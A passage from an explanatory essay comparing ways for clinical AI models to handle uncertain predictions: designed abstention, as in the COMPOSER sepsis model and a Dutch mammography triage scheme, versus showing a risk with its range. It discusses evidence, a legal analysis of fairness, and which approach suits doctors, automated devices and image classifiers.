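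COMPOSER, a sepsis model already in use, withholds some predictions because a case is unfamiliar, not because the prediction is fragile. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate". Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 6,217 sepsis patients before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. Deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 17% in relative terms, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. The before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes or isolate the effect of withholding predictions. When COMPOSER's score is uncertain, the later system described in *Development and prospective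 implementation* has a language model check for other possible diagnoses instead of simply deferring.

The argument for requiring a minimum robustness for every case is weakest when AI only assists radiologists who still examine every image carefully, and much stronger when the AI decides some cases alone. The Dutch strategy described by RSNA would let AI decide the 38% of mammograms on which it was certain, while two radiologists read the rest. In a retrospective test, this strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under standard double reading. The AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87).

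Double reading is a safe alternative for the deferred women, although those with dense breasts, particularly younger women, would need it more often. However, the AI was certain that one woman's mammogram was normal, although radiologists had found an early cancer. A minimum radius might not have caught this error either, since a wrong answer can be stable. Mammography also has no equivalent of the RCV, and repeat images expose women to more radiation, so developers would probably have to set the minimum by simulating changes in position and exposure.

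### A hard floor or a risk with its range

A hospital can also show a fragile result with a warning. Patient A's doctor might see "risk 10.9%, range from measurement error 9.1% to 13.0%". The 10% threshold lies inside the range, so the doctor can see that the recommendation is uncertain and still know that the risk is far below 30%. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a plain-language article from MGH CLAI, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, recommends both showing ranges and letting models abstain.

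A range also avoids a problem that a floor creates for patients close to it. With a floor of 0.2, a patient with a radius of 0.21 gets an answer and one with a radius of 0.19 doesn't, even though ordinary measurement error can move a patient from one side to the other. The ranges for these two patients would look almost the same.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare withholding uncertain predictions with showing them alongside a warning in *Unequal Uncertainty*. They assess both approaches under UK law, using lending and the prediction of reoffending as examples. They argue that withholding uncertain predictions creates a two-track system in which under-represented groups may more often go without AI assistance. They consider warnings easier to justify legally because the decision-maker still sees the prediction, although both approaches could be discriminatory. They are unsure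 whether warnings improve decisions, since people often misinterpret uncertainty.

The argument for warnings is weaker in medicine. A loan officer can't find out today whether an applicant will default next year, but a doctor can often repeat a blood test or examine the patient. So when the model defers a case, the doctor loses its advice but may gain new information.

For a doctor using a calibrated risk score, the range is probably the better choice, because it preserves useful information and a changed prediction near the threshold does little harm. The range offers no protection when an insulin pump acts on the result automatically, so a required minimum robustness with a safe fallback makes more sense there. The choice is harder for image classifiers with human review. Jabbour and colleagues compared withholding predictions with showing them without a warning, but did not test showing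 a prediction and a warning together.
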